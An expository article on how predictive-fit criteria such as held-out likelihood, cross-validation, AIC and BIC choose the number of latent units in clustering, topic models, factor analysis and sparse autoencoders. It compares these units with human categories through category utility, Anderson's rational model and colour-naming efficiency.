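# When predictive fit selects human-meaningful units in unsupervised learning

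## What are latent units, and how does prediction choose their number?

Unsupervised learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that looks for structure in unlabeled data. Many of its methods describe each item in a dataset using latent units, such as groups of customers, topics of newspaper articles, or traits behind people's answers to a questionnaire. A model infers these units from regularities, such as words that often appear in the same articles, and a person then examines the result and names each unit. Someone must also decide the number of units the model may have, usually written K.

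A common way to choose the number of units, K, is to fit the model at several values and keep the one with the best predictive fit, meaning the smallest error in predicting or reconstructing data, preferably data not used in fitting. This procedure is appealing largely because it needs no human judgement, but it does not guarantee that the resulting units correspond to concepts people already have.

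### One news collection at three values of K

Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham (2014), in *How Many Topics?*, analysed 2,225 BBC news articles, each with one of five labels such as "business" or "entertainment". They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds topics by approximating a large table of word weights with the product of two much smaller tables. At K = 5, the topics matched the five labels closely and averaged 445 articles each. The average would fall to about 111 articles at K = 20 and about 22 at K = 100. Greene and colleagues stopped at 12 topics, but with more, sport would probably split into football, tennis and athletics. By 100 topics, there would probably be units for single tournaments or court cases, and pairs of topics that share most of their top words and that no reader could tell apart.

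Splitting occurs when several latent units divide one recognised concept among them, and merging occurs when several recognised concepts share one unit. Greene and colleagues found both in the other collections they examined. In articles from six sections of the *Guardian*, a model with K = 3 put books, fashion and music into one topic, and politics and business into another. In *New York Times* articles from 1999, which are divided among four labels, repeated fits with K = 4 often split sport into two topics, one with "knicks" and "coach" among its top words and the other with "yankees" and "inning". The remaining two topics were both financial. So the units can fail to match the labels even when K equals the number of labels.

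Someone sorting articles into newspaper sections would think the separate baseball and basketball topics were a mistake, but a sports editor would not. Splitting the sports articles at random would help neither of them.

### Four families of model

A mixture model, or cluster model, assumes that every item comes from exactly one of K groups. Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, give the standard form, in which the probability of an observation y is a weighted sum over groups:

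$$p(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,f_k(y\mid\theta_k)$$

Here η_k is the share of items in group k, and f_k describes what those items look like. For example, f_k could be a bell curve, with θ_k as its mean and spread. Applied to text, such a model gives each article a single topic.

A topic model lets one article draw on several. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced the best-known version, LDA, in which a topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. To generate a document d, the model first draws a set of topic proportions θ_d. For each word position it then picks a topic according to those proportions, and a word according to that topic's distribution β_k, so that

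$$p(w\mid d)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_{dk}\,\beta_{kw}$$

In one of their examples, the model traced the words of a newswire report about a foundation's grants to New York arts institutions to four topics. They named these Arts, Budgets, Children and Education after looking at the top words, but a footnote reads "we make no epistemological claims regarding these latent variables" beyond their use in representing distributions over words.

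Psychologists mostly use factor models. Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, write the model as

$$x=\Lambda\xi+\delta$$

where x holds one person's scores on the observed variables (test items, for example), ξ holds that person's scores on the factors, and δ is the part of each variable that no common factor explains. The entries of Λ are the loadings, the weights that link each variable to each factor. The number of factors plays the part of K. A person does not belong to a factor as an item belongs to a cluster: everybody has some score on every factor.

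A sparse dictionary model approximates each data point as x ≈ Wz, where the columns of W are the features and z has only a few non-zero entries. The main example here is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose data are the activations of a neural network, the lists of numbers that the network computes internally as it processes an input. An encoder turns an activation into the sparse code z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximate activation. Because the dictionary normally has more features than the activation has dimensions, many different codes could reproduce the same activation, and the sparsity requirement narrows the choice. Dictionary size corresponds to K, and larger dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrower ones, as *Med-SegLens* (2026) reports for networks that outline structures in medical images. An SAE also has a sparsity level, which controls how many features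 may be active at once. Adjusting these two settings cannot separate all merged features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the activations, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### Training fit and held-out fit

If we chose K by fit to the training data alone, the largest K considered would always fit best or tie, provided the fitting procedure found the best solution for each K. Celeux and colleagues explain that a mixture with K groups is also a mixture with K + 1 groups in which the extra group has zero weight or copies an existing one. The larger model can therefore represent every distribution the smaller one can, and it can use its extra parameters to fit noise.

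In their example with enzyme measurements, what an extra unit described depended on the prior. A fit with three bell curves had one component with mean 0.19 that covered 61% of the data. When they allowed a fourth component under a prior that favoured overlapping groups, the component with mean 0.19 split into two, with means 0.16 and 0.26 and weights of 38% and 23%. Under a prior that favoured small groups, the fourth component instead covered the very largest measurements, about 1% of the data. The overall curve barely changed in either case, and the three descriptions fit about equally well even though they divide the data into different groups.

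Held-out data remove the automatic advantage of size. The usual recipe for topic models, which *A high-reproducibility and high-accuracy method for automated topic classification* (2014) sets out, is to put aside perhaps 10% of the documents, fit the model to the rest, and keep the K that gives the unseen documents the highest likelihood. Topic modellers commonly report the result as perplexity:

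$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_d \log p(\mathbf{w}_d)}{\sum_d N_d}\right)$$

where **w**_d is the text of held-out document d and N_d its length in words. Lower is better. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the model is on average as uncertain about each word as if it faced 1,000 equally likely candidates.

Too many units can make held-out prediction much worse. Blei and colleagues fitted the one-topic-per-document mixture to newswire articles and found a held-out perplexity of 22,266 with two topics, 220 million with five, and more than 10^264 with two hundred. As the number of topics grew, each topic had fewer training articles and so fewer distinct words. A new article then almost always included some word that was absent from its topic's training articles, and the model gave that word a probability close to zero. Smoothing, which reserves a little probability for every word in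 every topic, prevents this. The rise in perplexity was therefore a failure of estimation, and it would be rash to infer from it whether two topics made more sense than two hundred.

The score from a single split of the data also depends on luck. Cross-validation reduces that dependence. The analyst divides the data into, say, ten equal parts, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each part has served once as the test set. The analyst then chooses the number of units with the best average score.

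### Penalties in place of a test set

Other criteria use all the data for fitting and add a charge for complexity. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are

$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\,\ell+2d \qquad\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=-2\,\ell+d\log n$$

where ℓ is the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameters, d the number of free parameters and n the number of observations. The analyst picks the K with the lowest value. Take a mixture of two-dimensional bell curves fitted to 2,225 points. Each further group brings six parameters (a weight, two means, two variances and a covariance), so AIC goes up by 12 and BIC by about 46 unless the fit improves. The log-likelihood has to rise by more than 6 to justify the new group under AIC, and by more than 23 under BIC.

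The criteria differ because they estimate different quantities. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in equation-finding methods, describes AIC as an estimate of how well a model will predict new data. BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the parameter values that the prior allows. The marginal likelihood is also a kind of predictive score, because its log equals the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each observation given the ones before it.

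Description length, a measure based on coding, leads to a similar criterion. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) defines the best model as the one that allows the data to be described completely in the fewest bits, counting the bits needed for the model's parameters. Adding units shortens the description of the data but lengthens the description of the model. For large samples, this reasoning yields BIC's penalty, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) sketches the derivation.

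*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies the idea to SAEs. At 7 bits per number, a 768-number activation from the language model GPT-2 takes 5,376 bits to write out in full, whereas the sparse code in the paper's example takes 1,405. A dictionary with a separate entry for every activation in the dataset would need only one active feature per input, but would be enormous. A sparser code generally needs a larger dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error, so the shortest description lies between these two extremes. Reconstruction error alone gives no such stopping point. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no sharp bend in the curve. The paper treats this as some evidence, though far from proof, that no single correct decomposition exists.

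### When no candidate is true

Every criterion so far compares the candidates with one another, so none can find a true model if the candidates don't include one. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, call a set of candidates misspecified when the process that made the data lies outside all of them. In their simulation, the candidates predicted the next value of a time series from the previous 1 to 15 values, and the number of past values stood in for K. When the true process used three past values, error on new data was lowest at three, although training error kept falling up to 15 values. When the data came from a process outside the candidate set, no number was correct, and the number that predicted best kept rising as the series grew longer.

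Two kinds of error, distinguished by Preacher and colleagues, explain the pattern. Approximation error is the misfit that would remain even with unlimited data, and estimation error is the extra error that comes from fitting parameters to a finite sample. An additional unit typically lowers approximation error and raises estimation error. More data reduce estimation error, so more units can be added before the total error rises. Preacher and colleagues argue that factor models are always misspecified to some degree, because questionnaire items rarely relate to factors in a straight line and loadings are rarely identical for everybody.

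A mixture of bell curves may use several curves to fit one skewed group. The two-way split in the enzyme data reflected the skew of one well-separated cluster, which a single symmetric curve could not match. Celeux and colleagues remark that BIC has a marked tendency to choose many components on real data, sometimes the highest number considered. This may not harm prediction. Ding and colleagues accept that a selected model may be "simply the lucky winner among a few close competitors" and still predict about as well as any, but they warn people who go on to interpret it.

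### Four ways to ask whether a unit means anything to people

The most economical test compares units with classes that people have already assigned. Purity gives each unit the label most common among its items and counts the share of all items that carry their unit's label. *Evaluation of clustering*, a textbook section, works through 17 items in three clusters whose majority classes number 5, 4 and 3, for a purity of 12/17, or 0.71. The Rand index looks at pairs instead. Of the 136 possible pairs, clusters and classes agree on 92 (together in both, or apart in both), which gives 0.68. Much of that agreement would arise by chance, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) rescales it:

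$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\mathrm{RI}-E[\mathrm{RI}]}{1-E[\mathrm{RI}]}$$

The expected value E[RI] under random assignment is about 0.57 here, and ARI is only 0.24. Purity and ARI respond differently to splitting. If every item had its own cluster, purity would be 1, its maximum, and ARI would be 0.

Neither measure distinguishes a sensible split of a class from an arbitrary one. If 100 articles fall into five equal classes, and ten units each contain exactly half a class, purity is 1 and ARI is 0.59 whether the sports class is split into baseball and basketball or into two random halves.

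Tasks for human judges come closer to measuring that difference. In word intrusion, people look for the word that an experimenter slipped into a topic's top words. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) adds a word-mixing task, in which people judge whether eight words come from one topic or from two similar ones. Philosophy students did both tasks with topics that six methods had found in philosophy of science journals. Top2Vec came last on intrusion, with 69% of answers correct, and first on mixing. BERTopic led on intrusion with 90% and was unremarkable on mixing. The confidence intervals were wide, but the two tasks measure different things. Intrusion tests whether a topic's words belong together, and mixing tests whether people can tell the topic from similar ones.

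A more demanding test is whether people can name a unit and then predict its behaviour. In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) showed annotators seven documents and fifteen keywords from a topic, asked for a label, and had them rate how well seven further documents fitted it. They then compared these ratings with the weights the model had given the same documents. Annotators generally agreed with one another more than with the model. For some topics, they agreed well on which documents belonged, but the model's weights followed a different pattern. A unit can therefore be easy to name even when its name doesn't predict its behaviour well. NPMI, a popular automatic score based on how often a topic's top words occur together, did not rank topics as the annotators did, and its correlations with their results ranged from −0.18 to 0.01.

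Lastly, a unit may be useful for some outside purpose, such as finding a document faster. Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the TENOR of Labeling*, combined topic models with a classifier and tested how well each combination helped people label documents. LDA was competitive with two newer neural models, contrary to what automatic coherence scores suggested.

These disagreements carry over to the choice of K. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, fitted LDA to summaries of US congressional bills and compared the topics with 114 fine-grained labels. ARI peaked at 0.34 with 50 topics and fell to 0.22 by 200. Normalised mutual information, which measures how much knowing a document's topic reduces uncertainty about its label, rose to 0.50 at 100 topics and stayed there. On Wikipedia articles, both measures peaked at 100. *Determination of the Number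 of Topics Intrinsically* (2024) examines criteria computed from the model and corpus alone, and concludes that the "optimal" number depends less on the dataset than on the selection method, the topic model and perhaps the purpose. Prouteau and colleagues suggest that 10 to 25 topics may be enough to map the whole philosophy of science, while a scholar tracing one theory of explanation may need many more before any topic captures it.

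## Why might prediction favour the categories people use?

Someone who hears that an animal is a bird can guess that it has feathers, lays eggs and probably flies. If people keep using certain categories largely because they support guesses like these, a model that selects its units by predictive fit may arrive at the same categories. Psychologists have developed this account of people's categories since the 1970s, partly to explain why people prefer some categories to others.

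### The basic level

An object can be a kitchen chair, a chair and a piece of furniture, but most people shown a picture of it will say "chair". In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) called this preferred level the basic level. They argued that it reflects how attributes occur together in the world. For example, creatures with feathers are more likely than creatures with fur to have wings. If every combination of attributes were equally common, no way of dividing things up would be better than another.

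In "Basic Objects in Natural Categories" (1976), Rosch and colleagues took 90 object names from nine taxonomies, such as furniture, tools and birds, and asked 200 students to list the objects' attributes. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. In general, basic categories, such as chair, were the broadest ones whose members had many attributes in common. Members of a broader category such as furniture share only a few, and a narrower category such as kitchen chairs shares most of its attributes with other chairs. In further experiments, they found that basic categories are also the broadest whose members have similar shapes, and the first that children name.

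Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level as a compromise. Finer categories let a person predict more about an item, but tracking differences that don't matter for the purpose at hand is wasteful. Turning this into a formula proved difficult. One candidate was cue validity, the probability that an item belongs to a category given that it has some feature. This always favours the broadest category, since a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. The reverse probability, that an item has the feature given its category, tends to favour the narrowest, since a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general.

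### Category utility and the charge for extra categories

Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, started from the guesses themselves. They assumed that people guess a feature about as often as it occurs, as experiments on probability learning suggest. A person who knows nothing about an item then guesses feature f with probability P(f), and the item has it with probability P(f), so the chance of a correct guess is P(f)². Once the person knows that the item belongs to category c, the chance becomes P(f | c)². The utility of the category is the expected improvement over all features:

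$$CU(c)=P(c)\sum_f\left[P(f\mid c)^2-P(f)^2\right]$$

In their example, a third of newspapers are tabloids, and 90% of tabloids have a picture on the cover, against 60% of all newspapers. The utility of "tabloid" is 0.33 × (0.9² − 0.6²), or about 0.15. All newspapers use black ink, so ink adds nothing. A category with very few members scores low, however distinctive it is, because P(c) is small.

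Eight items can be grouped into two broad classes of four, four middle classes of two, or eight singletons. Each item has four attributes. The broad class fixes the first, which has two possible values. The middle class fixes the second and third, which have four values each, and the last attribute is different for every item. With no category information, a person can expect to guess 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.125 of an item's attributes correctly. Knowing the broad class makes the first attribute certain and halves the possibilities for the others, which raises the total to 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 2.25. The other rows are calculated the same way.

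| Level | Categories | Expected correct guesses | Gain | Gain per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 2 | 2.25 | 1.125 | 0.56 |
| Middle | 4 | 3.5 | 2.375 | 0.59 |
| Singletons | 8 | 4 | 2.875 | 0.36 |

Splitting a category can never lower the expected number of correct guesses, so prediction alone favours categories with a single member, much as fit to the training data favours the largest K. Corter and Gluck compare levels by the average utility of their categories, which is the total gain divided by the number of categories. By this measure, the middle level scores slightly higher than the others.

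So the penalty for extra categories determines which level scores best. If each category instead carried a fixed penalty, measured in correct guesses, the middle level would score best at any penalty between 0.125 and 0.625, singletons below that range, and the broad classes just above it. The table doesn't show how much effort a person needs to learn and remember a category.

Corter and Gluck tested their measure on three of Rosch's taxonomies: fruit, furniture and musical instruments. All nine basic categories had higher utility than the categories above and below them. This was a generous test, because every item in the fruit analysis was a fruit, for example, so knowing that an item was a fruit could not improve predictions about it. When they added an invented contrasting category that shared no features with the original, only five of the nine still had the highest utility. "Fruit"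 now scored higher than apple, peach and grapes. Real alternatives to fruit would share some of its features, and when the invented category shared two, apple and peach again scored higher than fruit. The level with the highest utility therefore depends on what else is in the dataset, as well as on the items being grouped.

Invented objects give a cleaner test, since nobody has everyday names for them. Gregory Murphy and Edward Smith taught people names for 16 drawings of fictitious tools at three levels of generality. People verified the middle-level names fastest, in 678 milliseconds on average, compared with 723 for the narrow names and 879 for the broad ones. The middle level also had the highest category utility. Hoffmann and Ziessler arranged the features of eight drawings into three different hierarchies, with the basic level at the top of one, the middle of another and the bottom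 of the third. Category utility was highest at the basic level in two of these, and the basic level tied with another level in the third. This is good evidence that people's preferred level depends on the features and not simply on a liking for the middle of a hierarchy.

### Anderson's rational model

Category utility compares existing groupings, whereas the psychologist John Anderson's rational model of categorisation (1991) forms its own. The model comes from a rational analysis, in which researchers work out what behaviour would be best given the structure of the environment and the limits of the mind, then check whether people behave that way. Anderson assumed that people want to predict features accurately, and that the world divides into separate categories within which features vary independently.

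The model takes items one at a time. After n items, the next one has these prior probabilities of starting a new category or joining category k, which already has n_k members:

$$P(\text{new})=\frac{1-c}{(1-c)+cn}\qquad\qquad P(k)=\frac{c\,n_k}{(1-c)+cn}$$

The coupling parameter c is the chance that any two items belong together. With c = 0.5 and nine earlier items, a new category has a prior probability of 0.1. The model multiplies each category's prior by how well the item's features fit that category, then puts the item in the most probable one. To predict a missing feature, it averages the predictions of all categories, weighted by their probabilities. The number of categories, K, can grow whenever existing categories predict an item badly, but how readily it grows depends on c, which the analyst has to set.

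A person could not feasibly compare every possible grouping, since even ten objects can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Anderson assumed that people keep a single grouping and update it. In *Rational approximations to rational models*, Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro (2010) connected Anderson's model to mixture models with no fixed number of groups. They found that an algorithm that keeps only one randomly sampled grouping describes human judgements well. Such a learner can form different categories if the items arrive in a different order.

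A recent successor does not assume that there is one correct level. In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) present a model that builds a hierarchy of categories, choosing those that carry as much information as possible about features, and combines predictions from up to 100 categories across its levels. They report that it accounts for classic experiments at least as well as Anderson's model. In one experiment, people learned to assign fictional individuals to clubs and were most accurate on each club's most typical member, which they had never seen in training. The model reproduced this result.

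However, participants in that experiment received feedback on which club was right, so it tested how people learn categories that someone else has defined. An unsupervised model gets no such feedback. Evidence from free sorting is less favourable to the predictive account. Ahn and Medin (1992), in *A Two-Stage Model of Category Construction*, noted that few experiments had let people sort items freely, and that those few suggested people do not group items by overall resemblance, whereas models like Anderson's would.

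### Colour words near an efficient limit

Colour offers a test on categories that whole populations use. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, analysed how speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies, along with speakers of American English, named 330 colour chips. They treated naming as a game in which a speaker has a colour in mind, says a word, and a listener tries to recover the colour. The information bottleneck, a general method for compressing data while keeping what is relevant, defines the best vocabulary as the one that minimises

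$$I(M;W)-\beta\,I(W;Y)$$

M is the speaker's intended meaning, a blurred region of colour space around one chip, W is the word, and Y is the colour itself. The first term measures complexity, which is how much information the words carry about what the speaker meant. The second measures how much information a word gives the listener about the colour. When β is 1 or less, one word for all colours is optimal, and as β grows without limit, every chip gets its own word. As β increases between these extremes, categories split one after another. β therefore plays the same role as K, and a vocabulary, like an SAE's dictionary, can be coarse or fine.

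Zaslavsky and colleagues computed the lowest value that any vocabulary could reach and measured how far each language lay above it, after dividing by β. The average gap was 0.18, where 0 would be perfect efficiency. The gap was 0.70 under an earlier theory that measures complexity by the number of common colour words. The artificial vocabularies were also closer to the real ones under the information bottleneck than under the earlier theory, with an average distance of 0.18 against 0.47. The results therefore seem to depend a good deal on whether complexity is measured in words or in bits of information.

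Given roughly how finely a language divides colours, the theory predicts well where the boundaries between its colour words fall. It does not explain why one language has more colour words and draws finer distinctions than another, because the researchers set β separately for each language, at the value that brought that language closest to the limit. The theory also relies heavily on human data. The distances between colours come from models of human vision, and the team used naming data to estimate how often speakers need each colour, though they tested the estimates on languages they had left out. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the approach to two domains whose perceptual spaces are less well studied, and finds that a sequence of efficient vocabularies matches parts of a proposed order in which languages acquire animal names.

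### Do language models and people compress in the same way?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that human categories are inefficient. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. From more than 40 language models, they took the items' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. They then grouped the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering method, using as many clusters as human categories.

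The clusters matched the human categories fairly well. Adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model by current standards, reached 0.60 and equalled or beat some models a hundred times its size. The match was much weaker within categories. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, but for most models such ratings had a correlation below 0.2 with how similar the item's embedding was to the category's.

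Shani and colleagues scored the efficiency of each grouping by adding its complexity in bits to the average squared distance between items and the centre of their cluster. The k-means clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters they tried. They conclude that language models favour statistical compression, whereas people keep less compact categories that support flexible reasoning.

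The first result is more convincing than the second. K-means searches for the grouping with the smallest squared distances, one of the two quantities in the score. Human categories were not made to be compact in a language model's embedding space, so it would be surprising if they beat an algorithm designed for that. The score also has no counterpart to Y, the thing a listener needs to recover, so compactness is used in place of meaning. Zaslavsky and colleagues fitted the trade-off β to each language, whereas Shani and colleagues fixed it at 1, even though bits and squared distances have no common scale. Both papers can therefore be right. People's colour words are efficient for conveying colours as people see them, and people's categories of furniture or birds are not the most compact way to divide a model's embeddings.

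*From Tokens to Thoughts* appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It seems to have received no direct reply this year, although *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) also treats language model training as lossy compression.

### What else people use categories for

Even if people's categories are good for prediction, people and models may be predicting different things. Category utility counts every feature equally, and Corter and Gluck acknowledge that real features differ in importance. Suppose the eight items above are plants, and the attribute fixed by the broad class is whether they are poisonous. If we count that attribute double, the gain per category becomes 0.81 for the broad classes and 0.72 for the middle ones, so the preferred level changes from middle to broad although the plants are the same. A topic model's loss covers every word in an article, including many that no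 reader cares about, and there is no reason it should weight words as a reader would.

Some relevant features may be missing from the data. Rosch and colleagues found that basic categories, such as chairs, are the broadest whose members people use with similar movements, such as sitting down. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025) describes categorising as learning to "do the right thing with the right kind of thing", and argues that language models have only text written by people who learned this through their senses and actions. Categories also depend on the learner's task, and not only on the structure of the world. In *SUSTAIN* (Love, Medin and Gureckis, 2002), a model of human category learning, a new cluster forms after a surprise, such as being told that a bat is a mammal and not a bird.

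People also want categories that explain things. Murphy and Medin argued in 1985 that a category holds together partly because people have a theory of why its features occur together. Corter and Gluck reply that people can learn which features go with a category even when they see no causal connection, as in experiments with artificial stimuli. But they allow that theories may help determine which features are relevant. That is a large concession if the aim is to derive human concepts from predictive fit alone, because the choice of features can change which level of category scores best.

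Finally, people need to be able to share their categories. Jennifer Freyd proposed in 1983 that concepts survive in a community partly because people can describe them to one another without much distortion. Simulations of colour naming support a role for communication. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained networks to play a colour-discrimination game and obtained vocabularies about as efficient as human ones, provided that the networks had to use discrete symbols. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, combined communication with repeated learning by new generations. Together, the two processes produced efficient, human-like vocabularies more clearly than either did alone. Ordinary topic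 models and SAEs do not have to make their units understandable to anyone, so they lack a pressure that may have shaped human categories.

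## When does held-out fit find the right number of groups?

A learner that weighs features as people do must still decide how many groups to form. Whether predictive fit gives the right number depends largely on whether the model assumes the correct shape for each group. If it does, an analyst with plenty of data will usually find the true number, or slightly too many. If the shape is even slightly wrong, the chosen number tends to keep growing as more data are added, even though the population stays the same.

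### When the model has the right shape

Suppose a population consists of three groups, each with a bell-shaped distribution, and the candidates are mixtures of bell curves. A mixture of two curves misfits the population by a fixed amount per observation, so the total misfit grows with the sample, and all the usual criteria eventually reject two groups. A mixture of four curves can represent the population exactly, because the fourth can have zero weight. Only estimation error or a penalty can make it score worse than a mixture of three, so when the criteria choose the wrong number of groups in large samples, they almost always choose too many.

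In standard likelihood theory, adding one needless parameter to a well-behaved model raises twice the log-likelihood by a random amount, which has the same distribution in any large sample (chi-squared with one degree of freedom). An analyst using AIC keeps the parameter if the increase exceeds 2, which happens about 16% of the time whether the sample size n is 1,000 or 100,000. Under BIC the increase must exceed log n, so the chance of keeping the parameter falls from 0.9% at the smaller sample size to 0.07% at the larger. BIC, unlike AIC, is therefore consistent, meaning that its probability of selecting the true model approaches 1 as the sample grows.

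Cross-validation usually behaves like AIC. Mervyn Stone showed in 1977 that AIC is equivalent in large samples to leave-one-out cross-validation, which uses each observation in turn as the test set. The chance of keeping the same needless parameter is about 18% with ten-fold cross-validation and 45% with a single test set containing a tenth of the data. More data does not lower these chances, because the parameter's harm to prediction and the noise in the held-out comparison shrink at the same rate. The harm is also very small, so the larger model predicts about as well as the true one.

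Cross-validation can do well under these conditions. *Regularized Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Latent Space Item Response Models* (Molenaar and Jeon, 2026) tested it on models that place people and test items as points in a shared space, where the number of dimensions corresponds to K. Cross-validation selected the correct model in most of the simulated cases.

The exact percentages in this calculation do not carry over to mixtures, because a group with zero weight can have any mean. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) examines penalties somewhat larger than BIC's. Its results on finding the true number of groups still depend on the true distribution being one of the candidates.

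### A model that always allows another group

Some Bayesian models avoid fixing K by allowing infinitely many groups, then estimating how many produced the observed data. The best known, the Dirichlet process mixture, has the same prior as Anderson's rational model of categorisation, in which new items are more likely to join larger groups. Biologists have used such models to estimate how many populations a sample of animals comes from, for example using genetic data on 216 impalas.

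Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, proved that this way of counting is inconsistent even when every group has exactly the shape the model assumes. If the data come from a finite number of groups, the posterior probability of the true number (its probability given the data) does not approach 1 as the sample grows.

A companion paper, *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013), shows why in a very simple case. All the data come from one bell curve, and the model's components are bell curves with the correct variance. With Anderson's coupling parameter at 0.5, the prior probability that all n items belong together is 1/n. The prior probability that one item stands alone and the rest belong together is 1/(n − 1), because any of the n items could be the one left out. These probabilities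 stay almost equal as n grows. Splitting off a typical item worsens the fit only by a modest factor that does not grow with n, so the data never rule out the extra group.

In Miller and Harrison's proof, the correct answer is one group. The possibility of splitting off a single item into its own group is enough to cap the posterior probability of that answer at about 74% as the number of items grows. Splitting off two items, three items and so on adds terms that shrink like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and their sum grows without bound, so the posterior probability of one group falls to zero.

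This failure occurs even though the model predicts well. Miller and Harrison point out that Dirichlet process mixtures estimate the overall distribution of the data at close to the best possible rate. A model can do that with any number of extra groups, provided they are small enough. In their simulation with four true groups, a typical result had four large clusters and a few tiny ones. Many researchers ignore the tiny clusters, but when Miller and Harrison wrote, it was an open question whether doing so always gives the right number in the end.

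It is also unclear how much the theorem matters at ordinary sample sizes. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) notes that nobody knows how fast the problem develops, and that the setting that controls how readily new groups form may matter more when data are limited. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the theorem to cases that Miller and Harrison did not cover.

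If the assumed shape of the groups is right, a simple fix is to assume a finite number of groups and put a prior directly on that number. Agostino Nobile showed in 1994 that the posterior then settles on the true number. Miller and Harrison recommended this approach but warned that misspecification, which they considered inevitable in most applications, would probably affect it severely.

### Why K rises when the shape is wrong

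If the three groups in the earlier example are slightly skewed, no finite number of symmetric curves can match the population exactly, so approximation error keeps falling as K grows. Because more data reduce estimation error, the best K then rises with the sample size, as in the time-series simulations by Ding and colleagues.

Take a made-up case in which approximation error is 0.1/K² and each component has five parameters, such as a weight, two means and two variances. In large samples, each parameter adds about 1/(2N) to the expected error per observation, where N is the sample size. The total is

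$$E(K)=\frac{0.1}{K^2}+\frac{5K}{2N}$$

| N | K | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.01625 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.00025 | 0.05000 | 0.05025 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 0.00625 | 0.00010 | 0.00635 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 0.00025 | 0.00050 | 0.00075 |

The total is lowest at K = 4 when N is 1,000 and at K = 20 when N is 100,000. In general, the best K is close to the cube root of 0.08N, so it doubles when N grows eightfold. The population is the same at both sample sizes, and the 16 additional components describe features of it that the smaller sample was too small to estimate precisely.

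The numbers in this illustration depend on its assumptions. The rate 0.1/K² is arbitrary, and if approximation error reached zero at some K, the best K would stop rising there. The formula for estimation error assumes independent observations, a large sample relative to the number of parameters, and a well-behaved model. Misspecification can change the formula's constant. The example also assumes that the fitting procedure finds the best solution for every K and that the analyst knows the expected error exactly, whereas cross-validation only estimates it.

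BIC's heavier penalty slows this growth but does not stop it. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, explain that the benefit of a better fit grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only with log n. Under BIC, adding a component with five parameters requires the fit to improve by about 0.017 per observation when n is 1,000, but by only 0.0003 when n is 100,000. In the made-up example, BIC would choose about 2 components when n is 1,000 and 9 when n is 100,000.

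*Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* proves that, when the range of K is limited, a broad class of criteria eventually selects a K whose best-fitting mixture is as close to the population as any candidate's. In the made-up case, that is always the largest K in the range. The paper also reports no known general proof that BIC-type penalties choose the smallest K when several fit equally well under misspecification. Such a proof would be little help in the made-up case, because every extra component improves the fit.

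Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that the general pattern holds for the Bayesian method that Miller and Harrison had recommended. They assume that the population is not a finite mixture of the model's components but that such mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily closely, and that the components meet some mild conditions, which bell curves do. Under these assumptions, the posterior probability of any fixed number of components goes to zero as the sample grows.

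The proof starts from an existing theorem, which guarantees that the posterior concentrates on distributions ever closer to the true one. Cai and colleagues then show that mixtures with at most K components cannot come arbitrarily close to the true distribution. If the components in a sequence of such mixtures converged, the limit would itself be a mixture of at most K components, which the true distribution is not. Otherwise, some component would flatten out completely or shrink to an infinitely narrow spike, and the mixtures would not approach the true distribution. The posterior probability of K or fewer components therefore goes to zero as the data grow, for any fixed K.

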